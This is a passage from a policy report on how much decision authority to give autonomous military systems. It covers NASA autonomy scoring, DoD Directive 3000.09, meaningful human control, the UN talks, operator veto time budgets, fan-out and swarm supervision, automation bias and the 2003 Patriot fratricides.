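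*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes an earlier attempt by NASA engineers to produce a rule. The engineers were developing flight management software for a proposed space plane and were repeatedly asked how autonomous it should be. They split the software into functions and scored each one on their eight-level scales for observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

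Designers, programmers and operators score a decision-making function by answering 35 questions, mostly on a five-point scale. Half of the questionnaire concerns trust, including how likely an unplanned situation is and whether a person could tell when to override the computer and come up with a better answer. The other half concerns costs and benefits, including the expected number of lines of code, the danger to the crew and the time available for the decision. A high answer favours more autonomy on some questions and less on others, which makes it harder for people to steer the result.

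A spreadsheet turns the answers into two numbers: the highest level of autonomy that people would trust, and the level that makes the best use of money. The team builds to the lower of the two:

design level = minimum of (trust limit, cost/benefit limit)

The first version produced a single score, which hid the difference between a function nobody would trust and one that wasn't worth paying for. Separating the two also shows the team what to work on. If trust sets the lower limit, the team can run more tests and train the users. If cost sets it, more testing won't help much, and the team should look for a cheaper design or a greater benefit.

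For the boat, the method might set a trust limit of 3 and a cost/benefit limit of 6 on the decision to break off a search. The team would build to level 3, at which the computer acts only after a person approves. That level is suitable only while the link works, so the team would have to score the lost-link case as a separate function. The choice of command level would be harder to handle. Proud and colleagues noted that they still had to add questions about dividing work between the ground and the spacecraft, which is much simpler than dividing it among an operator, a team leader and a mission commander.

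The team acknowledged that it had not yet calibrated the scoring, so a score of 5 did not reliably correspond to level 5 on the scale. The scores could only show that one function leaned toward more autonomy than another. People's backgrounds also affected their answers, and the team suggested averaging several users' scores.

In the first results, functions used during ascent tended to score higher than those used in orbit, and deciding scored lower than other types of function. Proud and colleagues considered the ascent result unsurprising because ascent leaves very little time. They linked the lower scores for deciding to NASA's long practice of leaving most decisions to people. But the questionnaire includes a question about how autonomously a function has already performed, so existing practice partly determines the score. A method like this may therefore confirm the old allocations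 it was meant to examine.

The two approaches work better together. The Defense Science Board's framework makes designers consider command levels and side effects that a score for each function leaves out, while the NASA method requires them to give reasons that others can dispute. Only a trial with real operators can show whether they will notice a bad proposal when they are tired.

### Uptake of the framework

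The framework did reach the Pentagon's research managers. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, cited it in a briefing for the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinates the department's autonomy research. Two years later Schuette, in a briefing also called *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeated its three parts as background but organised the group's work under four different headings: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and systems, teams of autonomous systems, and testing. Those headings suit a list of research projects, so the change doesn't mean the group rejected the framework. Still, the task force had wanted the framework to shape technology programs as well as designs, and Schuette names no program that had used it.

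Academics built on the task force's work. Husar and Stracener (2015), at Southern Methodist University, accepted the case against levels of autonomy and contributed to a replacement framework. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues said the task force's report prompted their article on misconceptions, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Murphy, in *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, used some of the report's concepts to explain how robots help after disasters. However, Murphy had co-chaired the task force, and Woods was among Bradshaw's co-authors, so some of this interest came from the people who had written the framework.

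None of these sources shows that the advice changed an actual military system. That is weak evidence of failure, because program offices rarely publish records of who allocated a decision and why, and an office could have followed the advice without citing it. The clearest sign of limited influence is that in 2018, six years after the task force's warning, Hoffman and colleagues still thought it necessary to tell military buyers that automation does not simply reduce the number of people they need.

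## Policy limits and where the human role must be recorded

Policy may forbid an entry in a buyer's allocation table, or allow it only with senior approval, depending largely on whether the system is armed. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't limit what a navy delegates to a mine-search boat. It also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

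### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, reproduced the new text and commented on the changes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The Pentagon can reissue the directive at any time, so a requirements writer should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

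The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase, which Scharre described as a centrepiece of the US position in UN discussions. A commander might exercise this judgment by choosing where and when to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets, since the rule doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

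Other duties are closer to engineering requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre read the new text as barring the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon without bounds on both time and geography. Somebody therefore has to set a specific time limit and area for each weapon.

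The directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand the system's controls and displays, for instance by clearly showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The controls and displays must also give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Part of the allocation table therefore has to appear on the operator's screen.

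Some of the directive's requirements are loosely worded. The 2012 text required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre called a softer requirement. Minimising failures now means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. The directive doesn't quantify either standard. Instead, it assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI, and to work with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on similar requirements for the department's AI principles.

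### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

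A weapon that waits for human approval (management by consent) will therefore usually count as semi-autonomous, and one that only allows a veto (management by exception) as autonomous. The choice between them in the requirements can determine whether the program needs the signatures of some of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same group, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In smaller programs, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, so the allocation of targeting decisions has to be ready by then.

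At the first approval, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and keeps engagements within set limits. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the displays, training and procedures actually let people exercise judgment.

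Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

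The table applies these rules to some invented weapons.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator selects each target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun at a staffed base that shoots down incoming rockets unless an operator stops it | No | It is a supervised defence against objects |
| The same gun with no operator able to stop it | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
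| The same gun with a mode for selecting and firing at people by itself | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes | An operator has selected a type of target, not a specific group |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars and disrupts them by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The tank-hunting drone needs review because of a definition the Pentagon added in 2023. Under it, a "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. Scharre considered this the directive's most significant clarification. Without it, a contractor could have claimed that an operator who typed in the name of a tank had "selected" every tank of that type in the area.

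The 2023 text relaxed the exemption for defensive weapons. Previously, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now an operator can supervise a gun defending a base over a network from somewhere else. The requirements should then specify what the gun does if the network fails, because the operator could no longer stop it.

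Under the directive, the Pentagon's acquisition office must require exempt programs to document why a weapon doesn't need senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. According to Scharre, the acquisition process had not previously required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed this review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, and any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver.

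Approval covers only the weapon that officials reviewed. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. Adding an autonomous mode to an ordinary weapon also triggers a review unless an exemption applies. There is no numerical threshold for "substantially", so programs will sometimes disagree about it. A tank-hunting drone approved for open desert would probably need another review before it hunted in a city, even if its software had not changed. A program office that expects such a change in surroundings should describe the intended surroundings carefully in its first request.

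Britain's policy is more general. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. Like the American phrase, this allows different human roles for different weapons, and neither policy defines how much human involvement is enough. But the British policy has no equivalent of the directive's detailed list of exemptions, so an American program manager can more easily work out whether a proposed delegation needs special permission.

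### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini tried to define it more precisely in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They argued that a person controlling a weapon has three roles: to help prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon goes wrong, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

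How much control those roles require depends on the weapon and how a military uses it. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew on a five-step scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first and strictest step, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has only a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, no person is involved.

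The proposal would require the stricter levels of human control by default, because people can't be certain how an autonomous weapon will behave. States could allow less control only for exceptions they had listed in an international agreement. A gun that shoots down rockets might be a reasonable exception, since nobody has time to approve each shot and its targets are objects.

The scale covers a single decision, the attack, so it avoids the main fault of scales that give a whole vehicle one level. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal also sets a clear default, which the American directive does not. Three officials can approve a tank-hunting drone under the directive if it meets the criteria, whereas the proposal would require the drone's operator to meet the strict default until states agreed otherwise. States have not agreed on a list of exceptions, so a requirements writer can use the scale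 and the default but will need another basis for exceptions.

### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its use

People can control a weapon in more ways than approval and veto. An autonomous weapon strikes when something in its surroundings triggers it, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposed combining three kinds of control to reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it.

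- **Limits on the weapon:** restrictions on its targets and tasks, on where and how long it operates, and on its effects, with ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
- **Limits on the environment:** using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- **Human interaction:** letting the user supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

For the base's gun, a limit on the weapon might prevent it from firing at anything slower than 200 metres per second or more than two kilometres away. An environmental limit might close the surrounding airspace to friendly aircraft whenever the gun is on. For human interaction, an operator could have a radar display and a stop button.

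These controls can partly compensate for one another. If a rocket arrives five seconds after the radar detects it, the stop button won't help much, and the system has to rely more on the speed limit and closed airspace. A slower weapon over a busier area would rely more on the operator. Requirements that cover only the human role at the moment of firing could therefore include a veto that nobody has time to use and omit a speed limit that would have protected a passing helicopter.

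The three kinds of control also belong in different documents. A contractor can build in the speed limit and the stop button, and testers can check both. The armed force, not the contractor, has to keep helicopters out of the airspace, so that restriction belongs in the concept of operations and the operators' instructions. If it appears only in an early planning paper, a unit may later use the gun beside a busy airfield without realising that the designers had assumed the airspace would be empty.

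Such controls don't automatically make a weapon acceptable. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the law requires enough control for the user to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them. They thought ethical concerns might require further constraints, especially on weapons designed or used against people. They also recommended that states consider criteria for human control during research, development and acquisition, while the design is still relatively easy to change.

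### Are these phrases too vague to test?

A tester can't measure whether human control is "meaningful" or human judgment "appropriate". A contractor could argue that almost any design meets such a requirement, and a government could adopt either term without changing any of its weapons. Governments acknowledged part of this problem in 2019, when the UN's expert group concluded that "further clarification" was needed on the type and degree of interaction between people and machines (quoted by Boulanin and colleagues).

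Defenders of flexible wording reply that no single human role suits every weapon. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make the base's gun useless against rockets, while requiring only that a person have a veto would suit the gun but be far too weak for a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the UN experts had also observed that some controls may apply in all circumstances, while the need for others depends on context.

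The reply justifies broad wording in a policy that covers hundreds of weapons, but not in the requirements for one weapon, whose buyers know roughly what it will attack, where and at what speed. For the base's gun, a program office could replace "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a maximum range, a minimum target speed, a time limit on each activation and a stop command that takes effect within a second. Everyone could then see which requirements an official was judging, even if the official found the combination inadequate.

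Vagueness is a bigger problem when people have to compare weapons or hold states to a promise. Two officials applying the phrase "appropriate levels" to the same drone could reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders could not easily show that either was wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default reduces this problem because anyone who wants less human control has to justify the exception.

### The UN talks

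Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. An expert group took over the discussions in 2017 and decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

The group adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the report's affirmation that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version omits references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.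 Those terms would have been among the most useful to requirements writers, because they concern properties that engineers have to design into a weapon.

Delegates also argued over word order. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account in Korean by a campaigner who attended, describes how "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States led support for the change. Egypt's delegate objected that with control first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to a machine. Ireland and Norway then secured an additional sentence requiring that, however people exercise control, they use their judgment to determine what measures the law requires and carry them out.

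Another dispute closely resembled the American question about the tank-hunting drone. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the Red Cross wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the final version has "the specific group of targets". According to OhmyNews, Pakistan feared that a group defined only by a data profile, such as people in uniform or carrying weapons, could count as specific. A weapon that chose victims from that group might then fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition excludes general classes of targets, but the UN wording is more open to interpretation.

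On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference agreed to a two-year process for developing an international instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of that year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

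The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

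The talks have not yet produced a new binding rule on the human role for requirements writers to follow. The law of war still applies, and national policies such as Directive 3000.09 set most of the detailed limits. But an autonomous weapon that enters development in 2026 could reach troops after the two-year process ends, so its buyer should keep a record of how people control it and why the designers considered that control sufficient.

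### Where the human role is written down

For about two decades, the U.S. military recorded what a weapon had to do mainly in requirements documents under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The services wrote these documents, and a council of senior officers reviewed and validated the most important ones. In August 2025, the Pentagon's leaders ordered the military to dismantle this system. They told the council to stop validating most of the services' documents and instead rank the armed forces' most pressing operational problems. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board was to match money to those problems.

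The change leaves more of the detailed requirements to the individual services. It may speed up purchases, but it removes a point at which officers from other services might have asked who makes a decision. A ranked problem such as "defend bases against drones" doesn't specify whether a gun waits for approval, so the service buying the gun has to specify it.

A program office may have to follow several generations of guidance, because older documents didn't disappear at once. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 cites the old system's manual in its rules on security before fielding. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists acquisition documents as of November 2025, and the list still includes a Navy instruction for carrying out the old system.

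The Pentagon requires software-intensive programs to use the Software Acquisition Pathway. During a planning phase, the program team sets out the users' needs and writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. It then builds and releases the software in short cycles. Frequent releases make it easy for a team to expand the software's authority gradually, so the planning documents need to record the limits of that authority.

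Lugo and Davis examined whether the pathway's rules would lead a program office to record this. They invented two programs and traced both through the planning phase. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, who makes the final decision. It has to run near the front line, where communications are unreliable. The other was conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient routes from known data on aircraft, weather and airspace, for human planners to review. Because both programs followed the same rules, a gap that affected only the targeting system probably arose from its use of AI.

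For each program, Lugo and Davis considered five issues: data, testing, cybersecurity, later maintenance and human oversight. They identified the documents the team had to write, then looked for guidance on what those documents should contain. They rated the guidance "Explicit" if it directly specified a duty, a responsible person, required content or a trigger for a decision, "Partial" if it was relevant but too general for program offices to apply consistently, and "Absent" if there was no meaningful guidance.

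The targeting system was rated "Explicit" for testing and "Partial" for everything else. Lugo and Davis found plenty of general direction on human oversight in the Pentagon's AI principles and its strategy for responsible AI, covering accountability, limits on use and the ability to disengage a system. But the pathway doesn't require a dedicated oversight plan, and it has no review gate to check whether people can actually supervise and override the software before development begins. A team could complete the planning phase without recording who may override a recommendation, or how.

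Testing and oversight received different ratings, even though the most specific guidance on AI for both came from supplementary documents. Every program on the pathway must write a test strategy, which gives teams an obvious place to apply the testing guidance, but there is no equivalent document for the oversight guidance.

Ordinary reviews of usability and correctness were generally enough for the flight planner, because a person can check a route against known fuel, weather and airspace data. The targeting system's operator has a harder job, because they must assess a recommendation that may be wrong for reasons they can't see and recognise when conditions exceed what the software can handle. They also need the authority and time to reject its advice.

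One analyst assigned all the study's ratings, and another might have called some of the same guidance "Explicit" or "Absent". Lugo and Davis also studied only the planning phase of invented programs, so they can't show how often the human role goes unrecorded in real offices, where a good program manager may write an oversight plan without being told to.

Their list of the main acquisition documents also omits Directive 3000.09, which would fill part of the gap for an armed system. The directive requires understandable controls and displays, and a record of why a weapon is exempt from senior review. But the targeting system would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person makes the final decision on each target. That would exempt it from the directive's strictest check, in which senior officials verify the arrangements for human judgment before development and fielding.

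Lugo and Davis recommended a separate route for AI within the pathway, with mandatory content on human oversight. In the meantime, a program office can attach its allocation table to the acquisition strategy it already has to write, and refer to the table in its test strategy.

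## Specifying human supervision

An allocation table may specify that the system acts unless an operator stops it. This gives the operator little control if they can't notice a mistake and stop the system in time. Their ability to do so depends on how long they have, how many other systems they are watching and how readily they trust the machine. Requirements can quantify all three, and testers can check the numbers with real operators.

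### The time to intervene

Suppose an army supplies remote outposts by drone. Each drone flies to a drop zone, uses its camera to check that nobody is underneath, and releases a pallet by parachute. It sends the operator an alert and a picture 20 seconds before the release, then goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. The drop cannot be reversed after the pallet is released.

The veto works only if everything from the alert to the arrival of the operator's command fits into those 20 seconds:

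link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + commanding ≤ time from alert to irreversible action

With some invented figures, the budget looks like this:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The alert and picture reach the operator | 2 |
| The operator notices the alert | 6 |
| The operator understands the picture | 9 |
| The operator decides | 4 |
| The operator enters the veto | 2 |
| The veto reaches the drone | 2 |
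| Total needed | 25 |
| Available | 20 |

The pallet leaves five seconds before the veto arrives, so the veto exists only on paper. (Under management by consent, the same shortfall would mean a missed delivery instead of a pallet on somebody's head.)

The designers could ask for the decision earlier. If the drone sends its picture 40 seconds before the release, the operator has 15 seconds to spare. But somebody may walk onto the drop zone after the drone takes the picture, and the operator would be judging an outdated scene.

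They could also slow the action down by making the drone circle once before it releases anything. A one-minute circle raises the available time to 80 seconds, but it uses more fuel and exposes the drone to enemy fire for longer.

A better display might be the cheapest remedy. An audible alarm and an outline around each person in the picture could cut noticing to three seconds and understanding to four, bringing the total down to 17 seconds and leaving a margin of only three. The outlines also appear only around people the software has detected, while the operator is there mainly to catch the ones it missed.

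Finally, the army could admit that the operator can't stop the release and openly delegate the decision to the drone. The requirements would replace the veto with another safeguard, such as a beacon that soldiers at the outpost switch on once they have cleared the drop zone. The drone would keep its load unless it received the beacon's signal. This is probably safer than a veto that arrives too late, because nobody will leave out the beacon thinking that an operator is watching.

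Navies have long done something similar with Phalanx and Goalkeeper, last-resort weapons that defend ships against incoming threats. According to Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, people activate these weapons, set limits on the speed and angle of approach of anything they may attack, and supervise them in real time. People can also physically disable the weapons. But the weapons will destroy a friendly target that fits the limits, so the most important decision is how to set those limits, which people do before any threat appears.

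A requirement that sets a time budget should state what share of attempts must succeed within the limit, rather than rely on average times. If operators need 25 seconds on average, many will need more.

Measured times can vary widely. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine had some flying experience, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person ran two half-hour missions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

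The experimenters assigned three people to each of four versions of the control station. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and advice on how to avoid them. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Once operators had turned to a drone that needed help, they took 82 seconds on average to send it a solution (standard deviation 58). When they hadn't realised that a drone needed help, it waited 264 seconds on average (standard deviation 240). These figures can't be used directly in another system's time budget, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time and replanning a route is harder than pressing a veto button. Still, failing to notice a problem caused a much longer delay than solving it, so a test that starts timing when the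 operator looks at the right screen would miss most of the delay.

### How many systems one person can handle

Researchers working on ground robots proposed a simple formula for the number of vehicles that one person can control, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a supply drone can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5, because the operator can attend to four other drones while one flies unattended.

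As Cummings and Mitchell pointed out, this assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may have to wait, because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed. They therefore added the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction includes 20 seconds of waiting, the supply drones' fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 50 + 1 = 3.4, so in practice one operator can supervise three drones.

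In the experiment, including the measured waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version of the control station. The drop was 36 percent even with automatic firing, which was supposed to relieve the operator. Problems that operators hadn't noticed accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the easier missions and 72 percent in the harder ones. The version with warnings and advice did surprisingly badly in the harder missions because its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so some of the differences may be due to the individual users.

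Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. For example, five supply drones that each need 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 150 would keep the operator busy for the whole shift. Cummings and Mitchell cited earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. That limit would allow 3.5 drones, even before counting any waiting.

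The formula also assumes that the drones are alike, that they work independently and that the operator deals with one at a time. It needs an agreed level of performance below which a drone counts as needing attention, and a buyer who sets that level low will overstate how many drones one operator can supervise. Waiting time grows as the operator takes on more drones, so a figure of 20 seconds from a trial with three drones won't hold for six.

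Averages also don't show when requests for help coincide. An operator can manage three drones that need help at different times, but bad weather may cause all three to need it at once. An operator who has just begun a 30-second task with one drone may not look at another's release alert until that task is finished, so the 25 seconds needed for the veto could become 55. A response-time requirement therefore has to state how many other systems the operator is handling at the time and what those systems are doing.

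Operators can share the workload by jointly managing a pool of vehicles. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023), in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, noted that many questions remained about how operators in such a crew would interact. The requirements would at least have to specify who responds to an alert, because each operator may otherwise assume that a colleague is handling it.

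### Commanding a swarm

Fan-out no longer applies when one command goes to many vehicles. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws on a touch surface to show how a group of robotic rovers should spread out. Each rover receives the drawing and works out its own part, so drawing for 50 rovers need not take longer than drawing for five.

The largest test of this idea was OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tried out swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns on US Army bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can. They collected data from one team during 12 shifts of the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, the team's commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated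 ones.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software picked suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes and flew home when their batteries ran low. Much of the mission followed a plan the team had prepared beforehand, which the commander released in stages.

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. An algorithm combined these measurements into a score every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 3.2 percent reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

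The figure is less reliable than its decimal place implies. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system since 2017. Their headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model made for a different task, although visual work was presumably a large part of the job. The noise meter also kept failing. On the five shifts with any usable readings, only about 22 percent of the readings were usable, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values from a similar range.

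A commander's workload may be low because nothing is wrong or because they haven't noticed a problem, so low workload doesn't show good supervision either. The half hour of overload also matters disproportionately if it comes when the swarm is about to do something irreversible. The trial shows that an expert can direct a swarm through a mission, but not that the same person could check what each of 100 vehicles was doing and veto a bad action by any of them.

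The commander also relied on other people to watch the vehicles for safety, change batteries and set up the software that passed on the orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles, in which the "swarm commander" planned the mission and a separate swarm operator gave the orders. A contractor could truthfully claim "100 vehicles per commander" for a system that needs a dozen people. A requirement for the number of systems per person should therefore list the whole crew.

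The number of vehicles an operator supervises can also change during a mission, as vehicles fail or the operator takes over someone else's. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such changes with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of a flock of coloured drones in which one drone vanished, then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen of them saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips, and the other 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24 with larger changes.

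When the flock was slightly smaller than in the previous clip, people tended to report a higher workload than when its size had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Small changes in size made little difference to accuracy, but people identified the missing drone less accurately when the flock had grown by eight drones at once than when its size had not changed.

Hunt and colleagues' interpretation is less convincing. They had predicted that larger jumps would shift workload further from normal, but the workload differences shrank as the jumps got larger. They still counted this as support, arguing that a big change "shocks" people into a mental reset. They also acknowledged that software could do most of this monitoring in practice. The drop in accuracy is the useful result for a requirements writer. If operators may have to take over a colleague's drones, the trial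 should include a sudden handover as well as a steady load.

### Trusting the machine too much

An operator with plenty of time and only one system to watch may still accept whatever it proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some or all of its identifying features were hidden.

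In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right. People changed their answers in 23 percent of these rounds. They were more willing to follow a human than an AI when the adviser was fully tested, but more willing to follow the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

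The chance of switching after AI advice also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20 percent for those with the least, 25 percent for those with a little, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more.

This finding raises a concern about planning a one-day introductory course, but the study didn't test a course. It compared people who already differed in their background and may have differed in other ways too. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The participants also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an operator in a control room often sees the machine's label first, which might make it harder to form an independent view.

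*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concluded from one of its case studies that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommended a consistent design philosophy, especially for systems likely to receive upgrades, and a clear explanation to existing users of any departure from it. An operator who has learned that a flashing symbol means "waiting for you" could make a deadly mistake if an update changes its meaning to "about to fire".

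### The Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows what can happen when a weapon has an override but its crew isn't prepared to use it. Its radar finds and identifies targets, and a computerised control station manages missile launches. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override".

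At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, in separate incidents that killed three people. These were two of only 11 Patriot launches, according to the news site Breaking Defense. In a short summary, Horowitz and Kahn attributed the incidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They wrote that an error in an automated decision aid started a cascade of human and machine failures, and that the units' habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it.

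The Army's air defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews, who didn't seem to take in what their displays showed, and about their "unwarranted trust in automation". A team from the laboratory spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and observing Patriot training and operations.

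John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, led the Army's later efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". He placed such systems in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and complete, reliable automation. The crew has too little to do to stay alert, yet the machine isn't good enough to work without them.

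A requirement for "human override" specifies a control but not how well people must use it, such as how many false identifications the crew must catch, how quickly, and after how much practice. A battery could therefore fully meet the requirement with a crew that never questioned the computer.

*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the computer malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during the Patriot's development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. On this view, senior procurement officials and contractors made the main decisions years before the crews operated the system, although human error also played a part.

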